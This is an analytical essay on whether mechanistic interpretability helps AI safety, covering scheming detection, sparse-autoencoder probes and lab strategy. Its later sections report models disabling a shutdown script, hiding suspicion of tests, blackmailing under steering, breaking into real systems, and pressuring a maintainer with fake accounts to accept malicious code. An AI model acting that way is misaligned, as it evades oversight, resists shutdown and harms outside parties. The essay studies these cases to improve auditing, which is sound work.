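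A scheming model hides its aims and behaves well until it can act on them. If researchers have explained only some of a model's components, the scheming could be in the others. Even a complete list of understandable parts might not rule it out, because the parts could interact in ways nobody foresaw. One participant in the debate didn't expect evidence from mechanistic interpretability to change the odds against scheming by more than a factor of ten, even if the field did well. Starting from even odds, a tenfold improvement would still leave about a 9% (1/11) probability of scheming.

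It could be much easier to show that a model is scheming, since an explanation might lead researchers to an input on which the model tries to take over. They could then run the model on that input and see what it does, so the explanation wouldn't need to cover anything else.

The participants also disagreed about how much of a model an explanation has to cover. GPT-2 small already achieves most of GPT-4's performance at predicting ordinary text. One side estimated that an explanation covering less than about 98% of GPT-4's performance would describe a model no better than GPT-3.5. An explanation covering 90% might therefore include only abilities that older, harmless models also had. The other side replied that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 probably differ in a few crucial places rather than by a little everywhere, so an explanation could cover one of those places without reaching 98% overall. That seems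 right for studying a known ability, but it doesn't help someone who has to rule out unknown ones.

### The case for exploratory work

Scientists often get hypotheses from selected examples. Geneticists worked out much of inheritance from peas and fruit flies, which they chose because they were easy to study. A circuit for completing sentences about Mary and John could be useful in the same way if what researchers learn from it helps them with harder cases.

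Researchers may also be unable to predict what a discovery will be good for. A commenter on *A pragmatic vision for interpretability* argues that this is true of the most important breakthroughs, and imagines Newton or Darwin trying to predict the effects of a theory before inventing it. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2021 study that proposed that MLP layers work as memories. The study recommended no particular action, but later researchers based methods for editing facts, including ROME, on its idea. Orgad and colleagues place Wang and colleagues' study of IOI in the same category and call such work "imperative". Early ideas still need later tests, though, since causal tracing turned out to be a poor guide to where to edit.

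Casper agrees with much of this. In 2023 he wrote that exploratory work is good and should continue, and that examples help readers build intuition. He also thought some circuit studies were thorough enough to leave little room for doubt. But he objected to exploration and toy problems taking up most of the field's effort. He asked researchers to be open about when their work is exploratory, and to be able to explain how it could lead to something useful.

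He also wanted benchmarks that compare interpretability with every other way of doing the same job. A benchmark would give researchers a definite goal and show which approaches are worth pursuing. Researchers could still start with a hand-picked neuron, but what they learned from it would eventually have to help with the job being measured.

Researchers can adopt benchmarks too early, though. Google DeepMind describes a project that began with the vague question of what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. The team explored for a month or two without a clear goal before finding a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the character. Only then did they have a testable question, such as whether holding the model to that direction makes the model harder to talk out of its rules. If they had required a measurable task from the start, they might not have found the direction.

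### Ten leads, two of them correct

Whether unreliable leads are worth following depends mainly on how much work it takes to check them. Suppose a company's chatbot has several faults and an interpretability tool returns ten possible causes. Two are correct, each for a different fault. Knowing a correct cause saves an engineer 20 hours, and acting on a wrong one wastes 15.

| What the engineer does | Cost in hours | Hours saved | Net |
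|---|---|---|---|
| Checks each lead by editing a prompt (1 hour each) | 10 | 40 | +30 |
| Checks each lead by retraining the model (10 hours each) | 100 | 40 | −60 |
| Acts on all ten without checking | 120 | 40 | −80 |

The tool is wrong 80% of the time in every row, but it's worth using if a check takes less than 4 hours (40 ÷ 10). The check also has to be fairly reliable. If the one-hour check wrongly confirmed two of the eight false leads, acting on them would waste 30 hours and cancel the gain.

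The company should also compare the tool with other sources of leads. If an engineer could get ten leads, one of them correct, just by reading the chatbot's answers, checking them would save 10 hours (20 − 10). The tool's advantage would then be 20 hours rather than 30, before counting the cost of building and running it.

This calculation doesn't apply to a claim that the chatbot never gives dangerous advice. A one-hour check couldn't confirm that claim, and a mistake could do far more harm than the loss of 15 hours.

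### Sparse autoencoders against a linear probe

Google DeepMind's researchers had put much of their effort into sparse autoencoders. In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues there tested whether these were useful for a practical task, detecting harmful requests from the activations of the chat model Gemma 2 9B. They compared a linear probe, which can use every number in an activation, with probes that could use only a few autoencoder features.

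The researchers expected the autoencoder to help most on unfamiliar prompts, because a probe limited to a few meaningful features should have less chance to learn accidental patterns in its training data. They trained the probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other sources. Some test prompts contained jailbreaks (wording meant to get a model to break its rules) that weren't in the training data. Others looked harmful but weren't, such as a request to put a dangerous-sounding sentence into capital letters.

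The linear probe was almost perfect, with an AUROC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A probe using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. With about 20 features, it fitted the training data and worked on similar prompts, but it did distinctly worse on the unfamiliar ones, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe trained on the autoencoder's reconstruction of the activations also scored 0.04 to 0.05 lower on the unfamiliar prompts, so the autoencoder seems to have missed some of the relevant information.

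Smith and colleagues are unsure what went wrong. The autoencoder may have learned the wrong features, or "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few features. They now doubt that even an ideal autoencoder would have performed best.

The autoencoder did help reveal a flaw in the training data. One of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts responded to question marks, and the researchers then found that all the harmful prompts were instructions, while some of the harmless ones were questions. A probe could have learned to detect questions instead of harm. The researchers removed this and similar differences before the main test. This also helped the linear probe, so the comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoder.

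Such a lead is worth having even if most leads are wrong, because anyone can check it by looking at the prompts. But finding it may not have required an autoencoder. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could also find misleading patterns and poor-quality data. *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing* describes how promising results repeatedly misled researchers at first, then disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative. Similarly, Marks and colleagues used a method called SHIFT to remove gender bias, but deleting gendered words from the biographies also works well.

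Smith and colleagues warn against concluding too much from any one result, because a success may not carry over to "less cherry-picked cases" and a failure may only mean that the task was a poor fit for the method. They were more worried that clear successes were rare across many studies, including studies of unlearning and steering. They decided to give autoencoder research a lower priority but to keep using autoencoders to explore unexplained behaviour.

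### Two laboratories change direction

By December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks, disappointed with its own and others' progress. Autoencoders still left large errors, self-repair made interventions hard to interpret, and the behaviour that now mattered involved long reasoning and many steps.

The team now starts from a safety problem and chooses a task with a measurable result, such as predicting which change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. It tries the simplest methods first, including reading the model's written reasoning. It still allows exploration, but sets a time limit, ideally two weeks, and requires a test at the end. The team holds projects on toy models and GPT-2 small to a higher standard because their results may not apply to current models. It still considers full reverse-engineering one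 reasonable bet among several.

Good results on a measurable task can also be misleading. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that does very well on a benchmark because it detects when a model writes "I should lie now", but misses lies that the model plans more carefully.

Anthropic's interpretability team made a similar change (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 3 December 2026). The team used to aim mainly to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts interact. It now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, especially monitoring models for misbehaviour they don't mention and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour.

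One reason to seek partial explanations is that a model's written reasoning may be becoming a worse guide to what it does. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The other main reason is that someone has to investigate why AI systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. Lindsey adds that fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, while turning activations into text has gone better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

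A partial explanation is better suited to showing that something happens than to showing that it doesn't. A monitor's alarm gives people a specific case to check, but the lack of an alarm may mean only that the monitor missed something. Wiblin, introducing a 2025 interview with Nanda, who runs the Google DeepMind team, suggests that detecting 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, as long as other techniques fill the gaps. Taken literally, that would mean catching 81% (0.9 × 0.9) and missing about one in five. A tool with that miss rate would be a valuable addition to other safeguards but a poor replacement for them.

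### Is the programme worth continuing?

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott think mechanistic interpretability should get fewer resources. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they compare neural networks to the weather, which meteorologists don't predict by following every molecule. They doubt that anyone could compress the behaviour of a large model, whose weights take up terabytes, into an explanation short enough for a person to use. The compression would lose rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

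They also cite a 2023 study of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. Researchers spent months finding a group of components involved in one task, but those components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the returns from interpretability so far as "roughly nonexistent".

The compression argument is strong against the hope of explaining a whole model or using an explanation to guarantee safety. It is weaker against explanations of single failures, which may have simple causes even in a very complicated system. Hendrycks and Hiscott still want researchers to look inside models, but they prefer representation engineering, which reads and changes patterns of activity across many neurons without first working out what each component does. Much of what the two laboratories now do is close to this, so the disagreement is narrower than the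 article's title suggests.

Orgad and colleagues are more optimistic. They call interpretability research actionable if it leads people to do something outside interpretability that they would not otherwise have done. They rate the proposed action on how specific and how well tested it is. Their examples include a fine-tuning method that changes a model's internal representations, and chess ideas that researchers extracted from a model and taught to human players.

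They admit that such successes are a small part of the literature. Other researchers cite interpretability papers mostly for their ideas, not because the papers changed how anyone trains or evaluates models. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of the submitted papers had at least one reviewer who marked them as not actionable enough.

Their definition of interpretability is also broad. One of their examples is a method that found which demonstrations were harming a robot's training and got state-of-the-art results with 33% of the data. The method is clearly useful, but it traces behaviour to training examples, not to parts of the network. It therefore supports the claim that studying models can be useful, but provides little evidence about circuits or neuron labels. The condition that people would not otherwise have taken the action is also hard to meet, because it requires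 a comparison with people who didn't have the explanation.

### Investigating misbehaviour

Investigations of real models are now the main practical test of partial explanations. Google DeepMind describes one of the clearest examples, an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests had fallen to 0%. But the model had also got much better at recognising tests, so the result might not show how it would behave outside them.

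Anthropic's interpretability team used a single pair of contrasting prompts to look for a direction in the activations that represented being tested. When they subtracted that direction while the model ran, the model misbehaved about 8% of the time. A transcript could have shown the model saying it suspected a test, but not what it would have done without that suspicion. The intervention showed this, and it required very little understanding of how the model recognises tests.

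The 8% should be interpreted cautiously because several other steering directions also stopped the model from mentioning tests but didn't lead it to blackmail, one of the behaviours the team was looking for. With those directions, the model may still have recognised the test without mentioning it, or the direction that did produce blackmail may have had some other effect on the model. Google DeepMind considers telling these apart a core difficulty, and warns against choosing a direction because it produces more misbehaviour. The audit therefore shows that the 0% was not a safe basis for trusting the model, but not how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

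In another case, Google DeepMind researchers investigated a model's behaviour without looking inside it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a test where it would shut down before finishing them, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. This looked like self-preservation. The researchers read the model's reasoning, which suggested that it was confused by two instructions it couldn't both follow. When they changed the prompt to make clear that shutdown took priority, the model always complied. The new prompt tested the explanation directly, although a model trying to preserve itself might also have obeyed a clearer instruction.

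Internal readings add more when a model leaves something out of its reasoning. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used such readings to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation in words, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description. Training rewards them for accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions. In the audit, the descriptions suggested that Claude sometimes believed it was being tested but did not say so.

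Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then checked their findings with other methods, including changes to the prompts. That is a sensible way to use a tool that gave forecasters no advantage in the CHIVE study. A description can reveal something missing from the transcript, but showing that it affected what the model did requires a further experiment.

The same distinction matters in investigations of real attacks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems during security tests. Investigators found these cases in transcripts. In the widest search, they scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan. They found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

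The transcripts record what the models did, but it is harder to tell what they believed about their situation. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Signs of "simulation" in a model's internal activations just before an attack could support that conclusion. To show that this belief affected the model's decision to attack, investigators would have to rerun it from the same point, with either clearer evidence that the target was real or those activations changed, and see whether it still attacked.

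In a later incident, by contrast, the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI (2026) and Anthropic investigated the causes separately and published their analyses on the same day. Investigators who choose which of a model's many activations to read may settle on a convenient explanation, and separate analyses make it harder for one team to do so.
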